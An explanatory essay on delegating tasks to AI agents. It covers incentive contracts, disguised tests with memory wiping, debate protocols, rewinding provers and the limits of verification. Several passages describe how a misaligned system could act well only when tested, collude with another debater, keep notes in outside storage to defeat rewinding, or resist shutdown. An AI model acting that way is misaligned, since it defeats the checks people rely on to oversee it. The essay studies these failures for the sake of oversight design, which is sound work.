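*Contracting for LLM Delegation* lets the agent choose a model and how many tokens (the units of text a model processes) to use. Output quality rises with the number of tokens but levels off at a ceiling M that depends on the model. The contract pays the agent a share of the output's value. If the share is below a minimum τ, the agent does nothing, because the first token would cost more than it would earn. When only one model is available, the requestor does best by offering a share of √τ.

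The requestor has to pay more when the agent can choose between models. The paper fits its curves to two small Llama models on a set of mathematics problems. With these curves, the requestor would offer a 23% share if the agent could use only the stronger model. Because the agent can also use the weaker one, the requestor has to offer about 37% to get it to use the stronger one. The requestor still does better at that share than by settling for the weaker model.

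The paper then adds a fixed cost of verification, which doesn't change the best share. The requestor pays this cost whatever share it offers, so the cost affects only whether the contract is worth having. In the case with one model, the contract is worth having as long as verification costs no more than M(1 − √τ)². In the bonus formula, by contrast, checking determines nearly everything. The results differ because this model assumes that the requestor checks every output and always measures its quality exactly, so α and β are zero and s is 1. The result therefore applies only to the cost of a perfect check.

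### A simulated comparison of bonuses

Su simulated a personal AI assistant to compare two bonuses, one based on the agent's own claim of success and the other on verified success. Each bonus was worth half the task's value. Su ran each scheme 20 times, with 3,000 tasks of varying difficulty and value per run, and discarded the first 300 tasks. A fuller scheme added a router that picks a suitable model for each task, regular reviews, and permissions that widen as the agent builds a good record.

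| Scheme | Tasks done successfully | False claims among claimed successes | Net value after pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 54.4% | 33.3% | 5,269 |
| Bonus on the agent's claim | 54.7% | 33.3% | −3,166 |
| Bonus on verified success | 63.2% | 14.8% | −766 |
| Full scheme | 81.1% | 11.5% | 6,986 |

The principal gained nothing from the unverified bonus, because an agent paid for saying it succeeded earns no more by actually succeeding. This is the s = 0 case of the bonus formula.

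The verified bonus raised success by nearly nine percentage points but hardly increased the agent's effort, which averaged 0.0036 on a scale from 0 to 1. Su's formula for success also includes a direct gain from verification, regardless of effort, but with the published settings this adds only about two points. The comparison doesn't isolate what caused the rest of the increase.

The low effort largely follows from the simulation's assumptions. Su set motivation to fade with time, slowly under the full scheme, faster under the verified bonus and faster still under the other two. For example, Su reports that effort without a bonus halves every 41.5 tasks, which is almost exactly what the chosen setting implies. The simulation therefore can't show whether a verified bonus would keep an agent working. Pay also doesn't explain the success of the full scheme. Raising its bonus by half changed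 the return on computing costs by less than 2%, whereas removing the router cut that return by 79%.

### Whether payment moves an AI agent

Contract theory fits an AI provider about as well as it fits any other supplier, since a provider is a company with costs and a bank account. It is harder to apply to the AI system itself. Su concedes that "we cannot pay a language model" and instead tested incentives described in prompts, using two real models and 60 tasks that a program could mark. Telling a model that its bonus and continued employment depended on success made no detectable difference. The success rate was 86.7% with these prompts and 90.0% with neutral ones. Sending the valuable tasks to a stronger model and allowing a retry raised success to 100%, at nearly five times the cost.

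This is weak evidence that incentives don't affect how models perform. Three of the four kinds of task were so easy that the models got them all right under every condition, so only 15 scheduling problems could show an effect. The prompts also promised a bonus that didn't exist, and nothing made the promise credible.

*Contracting for LLM Delegation* reports an experiment in which three larger language models were told to maximise profit. They chose a model and a token budget over 220 rounds, with a record of their last 20 decisions. All three chose the stronger model more often as their share of the output rose, which the theory predicts, but they spent too little on tokens. So a language model can follow an incentive, at least roughly, when instructed to, but the experiment doesn't show that it would respond to profit without those instructions.

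Training is a closer parallel to pay. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour more likely when a reward model or other grader scores it highly, so one can read the score as a bonus and the grader as a verifier. On this reading, no court has to enforce the contract, because the designers build it into the model's dispositions. The designers spend no more on a large reward than on a small one, so the agent's rent is no longer an expense. The difference 1 − α − β still matters, because if a grader passes careless work nearly as often as careful work, training has little difference to reinforce.

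Training rewards differ from contractual pay in several ways. A worker reads the contract and works for future pay, whereas a training reward changes the model after it has acted. Once deployed, the model may receive no rewards and act on the habits it already has, which may be the ones the designers meant to reward or others that happened to score well. The model also can't turn down the job, so there is no participation constraint. And a model shaped by rewards doesn't necessarily pursue them, just as people don't necessarily pursue what evolution selected for.

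### How much the size of the rent can tell us

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a gradual catastrophe in which AI systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, and some come to seek influence for its own sake. The economist Robin Hanson replied that this was an agency problem on an enormous scale. He argued that delegation would leave people worse off only if the agents' rents were also enormous, and he saw nothing in the economic literature to suggest they would be.

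Christiano answered that his scenario needs only ordinary rents. AI systems would use these rents to build up wealth and influence, and the harm would come later, from how they used that influence. Principal-agent models estimate how much an agent can extract from a job, but they don't cover what happens after the job ends.

The firm's numbers give Hanson some support. The rent rises with β, but a firm that checks every script would stop delegating at a β of about 0.79, where the agent's pay and the cost of the checks would equal the value of the accepted scripts. Competition should reduce rents further, since AI systems are easy to copy and rival suppliers can underbid one another. A requestor who knows how good the check is and can decline the deal shouldn't lose by delegating.

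But suppose the firm believes that β is 0.2 when it is really 0.6. It offers 14.3, which is too little to make care worthwhile for the agent, so every script is wrong. The verifier passes 60% of them, and the firm loses about 194 per script. The agent's rent accounts for less than 9 of that, so finding that rents are modest doesn't rule out a loss this large.

Most principal-agent models rule out this kind of mistake by assuming that the principal knows every action the agent could take and how likely each result is, and that someone can enforce the contract. Few models have an agent much more capable than the principal. These assumptions are reasonable for a landlord and a tenant, but people dispute whether they hold for advanced AI. If an AI system could do something disastrous that nobody had thought of, a standard model would leave that action out, and adding it by hand would decide the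 answer in advance. The theory is more useful for estimating the value of a given check than for estimating how badly delegation could go.

### Tests in place of payment

A requestor who can't pay an AI system can still decide what to let it do. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) treats access to tools, computing power and future deployment as incentives, since good behaviour can earn wider permissions later. Their advantage over wages is that software can enforce them. Using them as incentives also assumes that the system values being used. Su warns that the more a system has to gain from continued operation, the more reason it has to resist being shut down.

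A further difficulty arises if the system can tell when someone is testing it, because it can then behave well during tests and badly otherwise. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) propose that the requestor remove this ability by running the system on tests that look just like the real task and wiping its memory after each one. Game theorists call this memory loss imperfect recall. The system knows that there will be tests, but not whether its current task is one.

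In the model, the requestor can't pay or punish the system and can only choose whether to deploy it. An aligned system always does the job well. A misaligned one would most like to be deployed and do the job badly, but would rather go unused than do it well. If it does the job badly, it may fail a test and lose its chance of deployment, but if it does the job well, it may miss its chance to do the real task badly. Since it can't tell one occasion from another, it has to behave well with the same probability every time.

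Suppose the firm thinks there is a 20% chance that a system is misaligned. Good work is worth 100 and bad work costs 300, as before, and a misaligned system gains as much from doing bad work as it would lose by doing good work. If the system can recognise tests, the firm expects to gain 20 from deploying it, the same as from unchecked scripts. Suppose instead that the firm gives one disguised test and deploys only a system that passes. A misaligned system does best by behaving well a quarter of the time, so it fails the test three times out of four, and the firm's expected gain rises to 70. With three tests, a misaligned system passes all three only about 5% of the time, and the expected gain is about 78. The limit is 80, which the firm would get if it could identify every misaligned system.

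Chen and colleagues call this screening. There is also a disciplining effect, because a misaligned system that gets through still behaves well some of the time. The firm may even want to use such a system if it values deployment enough. Suppose it gains nine times as much from bad work as it loses from good work. It would then be willing to behave well up to 90% of the time in order to be deployed, and the firm's best possible gain would rise to 92. Unless the firm commits in advance to a deployment rule, however, it can get at most 80, the gain from perfect screening.

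Instead of wiping the system's memory, the firm could keep it uncertain by choosing the number of tests at random. Chen and colleagues show that this works equally well in the limit if the firm can commit to it, but that without commitment the tests are useless. To keep the system uncertain, the firm must sometimes deploy it untested, which the firm would rather not do when the time comes. Screening also works if the system picks up imperfect clues about whether a task is real, provided that the firm can commit and runs enough tests.

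Disguised tests have to resemble deployment closely, which is easier for a database script than for a year of running a company. The model also assumes that the requestor can recognise bad work. With the verifier's α of 0.1, an aligned system would pass ten tests in a row only 35% of the time, so a firm that relied on many tests would reject most aligned systems along with the misaligned ones. The tests can replace a bonus, but they need a more accurate verifier than the firm has.

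## How a weak verifier can check a stronger agent

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how a verifier with little computing power can accurately judge claims made by a party with far more. They call the stronger party, which plays the agent's role, the prover. An exchange in which the prover convinces the verifier of a claim is called an interactive proof.

A friend tells a colour-blind man that one of two billiard balls is red and the other green, but they look identical to him. To test whether the colours differ, the man hides the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, the friend answers correctly every time. If both balls are red, the friend can only guess and is right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is about one in a thousand, so ten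 correct answers can make the man confident that the colours differ, even though he can't see the difference.

The exchange has the two properties that define an interactive proof. Completeness means an honest prover can get a true claim accepted. Soundness means no prover can get a false claim accepted, except with a small probability. Both depend on the questions being unpredictable, since a friend who could see the coin would pass every round even if both balls were red.

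### A guarantee that ignores motives

To set the bonus in the previous section, the firm had to know the agent's cost of taking care and assume that the agent would respond to the bonus. Soundness requires neither, because it covers every strategy a prover could adopt, including those that don't benefit the prover. The odds in each round are the same whether the friend is joking or trying to cheat.

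The firm's β of 0.2 was an average over the wrong scripts that the agent happened to write. An agent that wanted to do harm could study the contractor's habits and write only scripts that he would miss, so the firm could lose 305 on each one. Soundness instead caps β for every false claim and every agent. With a cap of 0.05 and an α of zero, an agent that is right 80% of the time is worth at least 72 per script instead of 55, and a saboteur can cost the firm at most 20 per script on average.

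Soundness alone doesn't make the agent careful, though. If the agent is careless, the verifier rejects nearly all of its scripts, and the firm has paid for the checks and has nothing to run. The firm still has to offer a bonus, but at these error rates the smallest bonus that induces care is about 10.5, which leaves the agent a rent of only 0.5.

### Steps that nobody can write out

A theorem from 1992, known as IP = PSPACE, shows that one prover can convince an efficient verifier of the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the solution takes. The proof translates each step of the computation into algebra, so someone must be able to write out every step.

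Much of the work people want from AI includes steps that nobody can write out. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and decides which laws the company has broken. Someone might specify which passages to compare with which law and how to combine the results, but an expert has to judge whether a given passage shows a violation. The theory treats the expert as an oracle, a black box that answers questions. A database such as the web can also be an oracle. Experts are expensive, so a useful proof has to consult the oracle rarely.

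A proof system relativizes if its guarantees hold whatever the oracle is. The 1992 theorem does not relativize. Irving and Marshall, of the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote in 2025 that "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize". Guan and colleagues' reason is that nobody knows what capabilities AI systems will have. A more practical reason is that if a guarantee relied on some regularity in expert judgment, someone would have to establish that the regularity exists.

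The theory idealises the expert as an oracle, which always gives the same answer to the same question and whose answers count as correct by definition.

Even with an ideal oracle, no proof system can efficiently check every computation that consults it. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains the intuition behind a 2025 proof of this by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. Some outputs depend on all of the oracle's answers. Suppose an expert would answer a million yes-or-no questions, and the prover claims that the number of yeses is odd. Changing a single answer would make a true claim false. If the verifier asks the expert a thousand of the questions, 999,000 remain unchecked, and the prover needs to lie about only one of them.

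### Two provers and a judge

A second prover solves this problem. Suppose prover A says that the number of yeses is odd and prover B says that it is even. A weak verifier, here called the judge, can settle the dispute by asking the expert a single question:

1. A splits the million answers into two halves and states whether each half contains an odd or an even number of yeses. The two statements have to fit A's overall claim.
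2. B picks a half that it says A got wrong.
3. A splits that half in the same way, and the two continue until a single answer remains. This takes 20 rounds.
4. The judge puts that question to the expert and rules for the prover that was right about it.

If A's overall claim is false, at least one of its statements about the halves must be false, so B always has a false statement to challenge. If the claim is true and A answers truthfully, B can challenge only true statements and loses at the last step.

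Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate for AI oversight in 2018. They showed that debate covers the same range of problems as the 1992 theorem and that the result holds relative to any oracle. The provers in their model had unlimited computing power. In 2024 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced doubly-efficient debate, in which an honest prover needs only a realistic amount of computing power.

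Debate needs a truthful prover. When one side says odd and the other says even, one of them must be right, but that helps the judge only if that side argues its case properly. If B picks the wrong half, because it is less able than A or is coordinating with A, then A wins with a false claim. Chen and colleagues doubt that two AI models can be relied on to have equal abilities and the right incentives, with at least one of them truthful. They point out that the original proposal assumed that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Guan and colleagues add that oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any of the models can be trusted.

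A truthful and capable prover can still lose. In the example, B finds the false half by working out the answer itself, which isn't always feasible. Suppose A claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into a thousand ranges and states for each one that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these statements is false. B can quickly show that the number isn't prime, since fast tests exist for that. But to show which statement is false, B would have to find the factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. A may not know which statement is false either.

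Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, using primality testing as an example. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a protocol that aims to mitigate the problem, without claiming to remove it. B estimates how likely each statement is to be true and doesn't have to name the false one. Its estimates are good enough if A can't tell them from correct ones. For the large number, B might give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. A can't find the factor either, so it can't show that any particular estimate is wrong. But the estimates together imply that about one of the thousand statements is false, so A hasn't established that the number is prime.

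### Debates with weak judges

In debate experiments, the judge usually weighs whole arguments in ordinary prose, whereas in the theory the judge settles one small question. The theorems don't apply to that kind of judging, so whether debate helps is an empirical question.

Debate between two advisers seems, for the most part, to help a judge find the right answer. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reviews experiments from 2023 and 2024 with human and AI judges. The judges were more accurate when two advisers argued for opposite answers than when the judges questioned a single adviser, who had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

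*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used debate in training, with an AI judge's verdicts as the feedback. One experiment weakened the judge, so that it relied more on what the debaters told it, and compared three formats: an argument alone, an argument with a reply, and a three-turn format that added a rebuttal. The judge's accuracy held up best with three turns and worst with one, and the trained model's accuracy on validation problems followed the same order. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal led to nearly the same model accuracy as training with an ordinary judge and no rebuttal. Adding the rebuttal gave no advantage with the ordinary judge, because that judge's performance was already holding up.

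*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also reports a benefit. Its judge rules on each debater separately and may find both wrong, as it did in at least one debate. This is a sensible precaution if both debaters might be untruthful. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is less encouraging about AI judges. Its debaters had instructions to use persuasive rhetoric as well as logic, for three rounds, and never to concede. The judge therefore has to resist a skilled advocate of the wrong answer, which the step-by-step protocol doesn't require.

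### One prover and a result that tolerates errors

Chen and colleagues do without the second prover by restricting the computation. They call a computation ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers can't change the output. Checking whether most of a million answers are yes can be very robust. If 60% are yes, someone would have to change 10% of all the answers to remove the majority. But changing a single answer changes whether the number of yeses is odd, so a computation that outputs this isn't robust at all.

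With a robust computation, the verifier can rely on spot checks. Suppose a false result requires more than 5% of the oracle answers to be wrong. Each random check then has at least a 5% chance of hitting a wrong answer, and 60 checks miss them all with probability at most

0.95^60 ≈ 0.046.

The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the length of the computation, so 60 checks give the same assurance for a billion answers as for a million. The number rises as ε falls, and at an ε of 0.5% the verifier needs about 600 checks for that assurance.

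The prover mustn't be able to choose its answers after it learns which ones the verifier will check. Chen and colleagues' cheapest protocol for robust computations prevents this as follows:

1. The prover runs the computation and lists every question it put to the oracle, with the answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short fingerprint of the list. Finding a different list with the same fingerprint would take an infeasible amount of computing.
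3. It proves, by a standard method, that the answers on the list lead to the claimed output.
4. The verifier picks entries at random. The prover reveals them and shows that they match the fingerprint.
5. The verifier puts those questions to the oracle and rejects the result if any answer differs.

A prover with a false result must either list many wrong answers, which the spot checks would probably expose, or fake one of the other steps, which is infeasible. Chen and colleagues also give a protocol that is sound against provers with unlimited computing power, but it requires more work from the verifier. The work grows further if later questions depend on earlier answers, because the verifier can then confirm that the expert would answer a question as listed, but cannot directly confirm that it was the right question to ask. The protocol therefore sorts the questions into levels and has the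 prover justify each level in turn.

The firm can use the sampling step almost unchanged. Suppose a script counts as wrong only if it corrupts more than 5% of the customer records. The contractor compares 60 random records in the trial copy with the originals and rejects the script if any differ. If the check still costs 5 and a correct script corrupts nothing, α is zero and β is at most 0.046, so delegation is worth at least 72. If wrong scripts instead corrupt only 1% of the records but still cost the firm 300, the 60 checks miss the fault 55% of the time, and the value of delegation falls to 42.

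Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption when the oracle is a person. People make mistakes, so an output doesn't mean much if changing a handful of their answers would change it. They suggest that designers could make many tasks robust by adding redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority answer.

This works badly for tasks in which every part has to be right, such as one of the paper's own examples, in which a model writes a long legal contract. Suppose the contract has 1,000 clauses, one of them is bad, and five lawyers judge each clause. The prover needs to misreport only three of the 5,000 judgments to turn the majority on the bad clause. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one misreport, the verifier would have to check more than 3,000 judgments. A database script with one fatal line raises the same difficulty.

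Their other approach restricts the oracle. If the oracle is a polynomial of fairly low degree, the verifier needs to consult it only once. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so checking one random point will almost certainly expose a prover that reports the wrong polynomial. One can convert any database into this form, but the random point will usually not correspond to any entry in the database. The oracle must therefore answer questions that lie between the real ones, and it is hard to see how a human expert could do that.

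Both routes require the verifier to have a written description of the computation, even if it couldn't run the computation itself. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do when nobody can write one, as with many tasks people want to delegate.

### Returning the prover to an earlier state

The fingerprint in the protocol above relies on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard to compute. Guan and colleagues replace it with a procedure that is possible only because the prover is software. The verifier saves a copy of the prover's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another.

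A prover without a fixed list of answers could otherwise choose each answer to fit the earlier questions. Restoring it to a saved state erases its record of those questions, so each answer can depend only on that state and the current question. The answers are therefore the same as if the prover had written them all down in advance. The tests in the previous section also wiped the agent's memory, but their value depended on a misaligned system's goals. This method works against any prover, even one with unlimited computing power.

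The whole protocol runs like this:

1. The prover carries out the computation and records every step, including the oracle's answers. It encodes the record so that any two different records differ in many places, and it keeps the result.
2. The verifier reads a few places in the encoded record, restoring the prover before each question, to check that the record leads to the claimed output.
3. It picks some of the oracle calls at random and, with the prover's help, recovers each question and answer from the record.
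4. It puts those questions to the oracle and accepts only if everything matches.

The computation still has to be robust, because the last two steps are the same spot check as before. The verifier processes the description of the computation once. After that, for a given ε, its work depends mainly on the length of the input and the output. The honest prover's work grows in proportion to the computation.

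Guan and colleagues tried the protocol on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Their oracle was a classifier that takes only six pixels of an image and identifies the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. The computation gave the classifier many random sets of six pixels from one image and checked whether most of its outputs matched a proposed digit. They used 50 images, with between 256 and about 67 million (2^26) sets of pixels from each, and set the protocol's error below one in a trillion.

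| Views | Verifier's oracle queries | Verifier's time compared with direct evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 times as long |
| About 1 million | 76 | 4 times as long |
| About 4 million | 76 | 1.2 times as long |
| About 17 million | 78 | 0.39 times as long |
| About 67 million | 80 | 0.12 times as long |

The figures are medians. The number of queries hardly changes, because the median computation had an ε of about 0.3 at every size. With an ε of 0.05, the same assurance would take about 550 queries. The verifier becomes faster than direct evaluation at about seven million views. That comparison is unfavourable to the protocol, because both sides looked up the classifier's answers in a prepared table. If each query meant running a large model or consulting a person, the verifier would become faster at far fewer views. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation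 at the larger sizes.

Every prover was honest, so the experiment measured the resources used, not resistance to cheating. Guan and colleagues also selected images whose computations were robust. They concede that a verifier could have estimated this majority without any prover, by sampling about as many views as it queried. The same is true of the contractor's 60 records. A prover becomes necessary when the computation processes the oracle's answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and this experiment did neither.

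A second experiment, without an oracle, compared rewinding with Flock, an efficient proof system that relies on fingerprints. The rewound prover was about twice as fast because it didn't have to compute fingerprints and could work at a lower security setting. The lower setting is enough because a rewound prover gets only one attempt, which the verifier sees, while a cheating prover in a fingerprint system can work alone and retry in secret until it gets challenges that suit it.

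Rewinding works only if the verifier resets everything the prover can write to, and Guan and colleagues stress that soundness fails if a cheating prover has outside storage. A model that only answers questions can be fully reset, but an agent with tools may leave notes in a file, a log or the trial database. The verifier also has to control the machine the model runs on, which a firm that rents a model over the internet does not. The experiment left out the work of saving and restoring the state, although each restore of a real model requires copying its state.

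| | Debate | Single prover, robust computation | Rewound prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the judge or verifier must trust | One of two provers | Nobody | Nobody |
| The computation | Someone can describe it | Someone can describe it, and it is ε-robust | Someone can describe it, and it is ε-robust |
| What exposes a changed story | The opposing prover | A fingerprint or checksum | Restoring the saved state |
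| Where it can fail | Neither prover can find the flaw | A few wrong answers decide the result | The prover keeps notes elsewhere |

### Verifiers who make mistakes

In all three designs, the verifier is an algorithm that carries out every check perfectly, and people serve only as the oracle. Zhang and colleagues instead make the verifier a person, who questions a language model about a fixed claim, rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it once enough checks have passed.

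Two numbers describe each round. The first, q, is the highest probability with which a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. The second, c, is the lowest probability that the person does carry it out correctly. In the worst case a false claim passes every check that the person gets wrong, so it passes a round with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The evidence starts at 1, and every passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄. If the person accepts only when the evidence reaches 1/δ, the probability of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, whatever the model does. This holds even if the person decides along the way when to stop checking.

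Suppose the contractor compares each record correctly with probability 0.99. For a script that corrupts more than 5% of the records, q is 0.95 and q̄ is 0.9505. With δ at 0.05, 60 passed checks are still enough, so his mistakes hardly affect β, but they can greatly increase α. A correct script is certain to pass only if he makes no mistakes in 60 comparisons, which has a probability of 0.55. In the worst case, he wrongly rejects the other 45% of correct scripts, and the value of delegation falls from 72 to 36. Checking every apparent error a second time would recover nearly all of this loss and keep β just under 0.05, provided that his mistakes on the two checks are independent.

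Completeness also depends on the model giving adequate answers, which Zhang and colleagues represent with a third number. A true claim is accepted with at least the probability that, in every round, the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly. More checks therefore protect better against false claims but give a true claim more chances to fail, and sometimes no number of checks meets both targets. In their running example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Suppose the schedule must meet 100 requirements, and the organiser checks one at random each round and is correct 90% of the time. The organiser then needs more than 300 passed checks to reach a δ of 0.05, but has only a 12% chance of getting through even 20 checks without a mistake.

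The random draws matter because a model that could influence the questions might steer them away from the conflict. An organiser can still follow up suspicious entries, as long as each round has a fixed chance of being a random draw. If half the rounds are random, the number of checks needed roughly doubles.

Splitting a review into small checks can help when one person can't reliably check the whole. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a person to check a matrix multiplication, with targets of at most 5% false acceptances and 10% false rejections. Redoing the multiplication by hand is an exact check in principle, but they assume the person gets it right only 94% of the time, so the bound on false acceptances is 6.2%, above the 5% target. The alternative is five quick randomised tests, each of which catches a wrong result at least half the time. Together they lower the bound to 3.3%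 and keep false rejections below 9%. However, if the full multiplication were only half as demanding as they assume, it would meet both targets and produce fewer false rejections than the five tests.

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has tested the model with people. Its parameters would also be hard to measure. The value of c has to hold against every prover, including one that gives accurate answers in a hard-to-check layout, so an average success rate from a study of reviewers wouldn't establish it.

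Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which a second language model acted as the verifier and chose its own challenges instead of following prescribed checks. On hard science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6% of the answers that a stronger model knew were wrong but defended anyway, and 9% when that model also knew that the verifier was smaller. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, where the stronger model gave honest answers, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong answers without a revision and only 25% of the right ones. The difference may be due to chance, but if α is 0.75 and β is 0.32, no bonus tied to Haiku's verdict would give an agent a reason to take care. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger verifier, checked GPT-5.5 on the same questions and accepted 74% of the right answers and 37% of the wrong ones.

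## The gap between passing the check and doing what was wanted

The proofs in the last section limit how often a weak verifier accepts a false claim, but they need a written claim or description of the computation. They don't show that this claim or computation was the one the requestor cared about. The firm's numbers have a similar gap. In them, a script counts as correct if it does what the firm wanted, but the contractor can only check it against what the firm asked for.

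A potter wants to fire pots in her spare room. She asks an electrician for six sockets along the back wall, and an inspector tests the finished wiring against the safety regulations and passes it. What she wants, what she requests, the criterion the inspector applies and the effect of the work once she uses the room are four different things. Even if the inspector makes no mistakes, the job can go wrong between any two of them:

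- The request leaves out part of what she wants. She never mentioned the kiln, so the electrician fitted an ordinary circuit. It is safe and legal, and it cuts out whenever the kiln heats up.
- The criterion leaves out part of the request. The electrician fitted four sockets, which comply with the regulations as well as six would.
- The effect depends on something that the criterion doesn't cover. The inspector tested the circuit cold. After months of heating and cooling, a connection works loose and a socket burns out.

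Suppose that 5% of the scripts that follow the firm's request also drop a field the firm forgot to mention, each costing the firm the usual 300. The contractor accepts these as readily as the rest. The firm's gain then falls from 55 per script to about 41, and if 19% dropped the field, the firm would gain nothing by delegating. One accepted script in ten is wrong, about twice as many as the contractor's error rates imply. Better checking can't fix this, since even with a contractor who never made a mistake the gain would be 59, compared with 75 if the request had also been complete.

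### The case for relying on the check

People who hope to delegate work they couldn't do themselves often rely on an argument like this:

1. Judging a finished piece of work usually takes much less time and skill than producing it.
2. A party that couldn't do the work can therefore still tell good work from bad.
3. If that party accepts only work it has judged good, the agent has to do good work to get it accepted.
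4. So a weak party can safely delegate to a stronger one, whatever the stronger one's motives.

The argument works best for problems with short certificates. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding them is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second. NP is the class of problems in which a "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly.

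Jan Leike (2022), then at OpenAI, extended the point well beyond mathematics in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He hoped that AI systems would produce research on AI safety while people concentrated on evaluating it. He observed that a football crowd can tell who is winning, and that shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. His most relevant example is peer review. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours, and reviewing it takes about 12. Yet reviewing committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

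That figure is less impressive than it sounds. The conference rejects roughly three-quarters of submissions, and two committees that each rejected that share at random would agree on more than 60% of them. Agreement also doesn't show that the accepted papers are right, since both committees may miss the same problems.

Leike lists exceptions to his claim that evaluating work is easier than producing it. It is easier to write your own signature than to judge whether a squiggle is your signature. Food supplements often don't contain what the label promises, because buyers would need a laboratory to find out. He also warns that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. If reviewers suspect that a program contains hidden malicious code, they can't safely run it, and rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding the flaw.

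### Work that is easier to do than to judge

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thinks the examples are a biased sample. His post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* points out that NP is by definition the class of problems whose answers are easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can do this, but no method can determine, for every program, whether it stops.

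A commenter replied that any program that isn't obviously fine should be sent back, and the firm could do the same with scripts. Suppose the contractor rejects every script he can't follow completely, and this reduces β to zero. The firm then gains more than 55 only if he can follow at least three-quarters of the correct scripts. The policy also fails if the agent can write a bad script that looks obviously fine.

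The commenter replied that finding a security hole in a large program is very hard, but confirming one that somebody else has found is usually easy, and other AI systems could do the finding. The commenter had looked at entries from a contest for innocent-looking malicious code, and laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out. This helps a lot, but it doesn't establish that a program is safe. A hole proves that a program is unsafe, but there is usually no equally short proof that a program has no holes. If the AI critics stop reporting holes, they may have found them all or may be unable to find the rest.

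Wentworth's other objection, in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), is that people who try to outsource thinking they couldn't do themselves will by default get poor results, and often won't notice. Jonathan Paulson commented that this "proves way too much", since most office work is such outsourcing. Wentworth replied that outsourcing mostly works when the buyer could have done the job, when the buyer wants a fairly standard product, or when the real aim is only to keep up appearances. Paulson answered that no chief executive could design an iPhone or an airliner alone. Wentworth thought the test was whether the executive could have done any one piece of the work, and guessed that Steve Jobs could and his successor couldn't.

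That guess would be hard to test, but a smaller example shows how a check can protect buyers from bad work without getting them good work. Wentworth's uncle, who is in the septic business, paid for a simple app to keep track of his customers and got a slow, buggy one. He noticed that it was bad, so in that sense his check worked. But he couldn't tell in advance which developers were competent, and he had limited resources for trying again.

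The commenter DirectedEvolution argued that a non-expert can still outsource a project successfully, provided that its success is easy to judge, the buyer can offer a credible and sufficient reward, and some group of experts can do the job. John F. Kennedy could have offered a prize for a Moon landing without knowing how to build a rocket. Louis XV couldn't have bought a smallpox vaccine that way, because nobody at the time had a standard way to tell whether a treatment worked. Wentworth largely accepted this and concluded that people should study a subject before they outsource it, so that they can check more of the work.

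A buyer can also be satisfied with a bad product. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth claims that if he researched almost any object in his house in depth, he would find flaws he hadn't noticed and would have paid to fix. Manufacturers have no reason to fix what buyers don't notice. One commenter reported that looking into popular products had mostly turned up clever features instead. Wentworth admits that his claim would be costly to test.

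He also gives the example of choosing the best fridge for his long-term values. Even with unlimited computing power, he couldn't write a test for this, because he doesn't understand those values well enough. A commenter replied that the difficulty isn't computational, because nobody has stated a definite problem to compute.

Both sides are often right, but about different properties of the same work. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, observes that engineers need years to write a website like Instagram's, but that anyone can quickly check whether it works. Still, no one can quickly rule out security holes or tell whether the site will make its users unhappy. Leike is right about properties that show up in a test, or in a result the requestor can observe while a failure is still tolerable. Wentworth is right about flaws that appear only in rare or hostile conditions, and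 about qualities the requestor doesn't know to look for. In AI safety, *video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* similarly distinguishes research that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods from conceptual research. The talk recommends automating the checkable kind first and using it to help with the conceptual kind.

### What selection does to β

A false-accept rate of 0.2 describes a wrong script that the agent happened to submit. If the agent writes several and submits one that it knows will pass, the rate that matters is the chance that at least one passes. For n wrong candidates that pass or fail independently, this is

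1 − (1 − β)^n.

If β is 0.2 and there are ten candidates, the probability that at least one passes is 0.89. If β is 0.01 and there are 500 candidates, the probability is 0.99. Keeping it below 0.05 with 500 candidates would require a β of about 0.0001.

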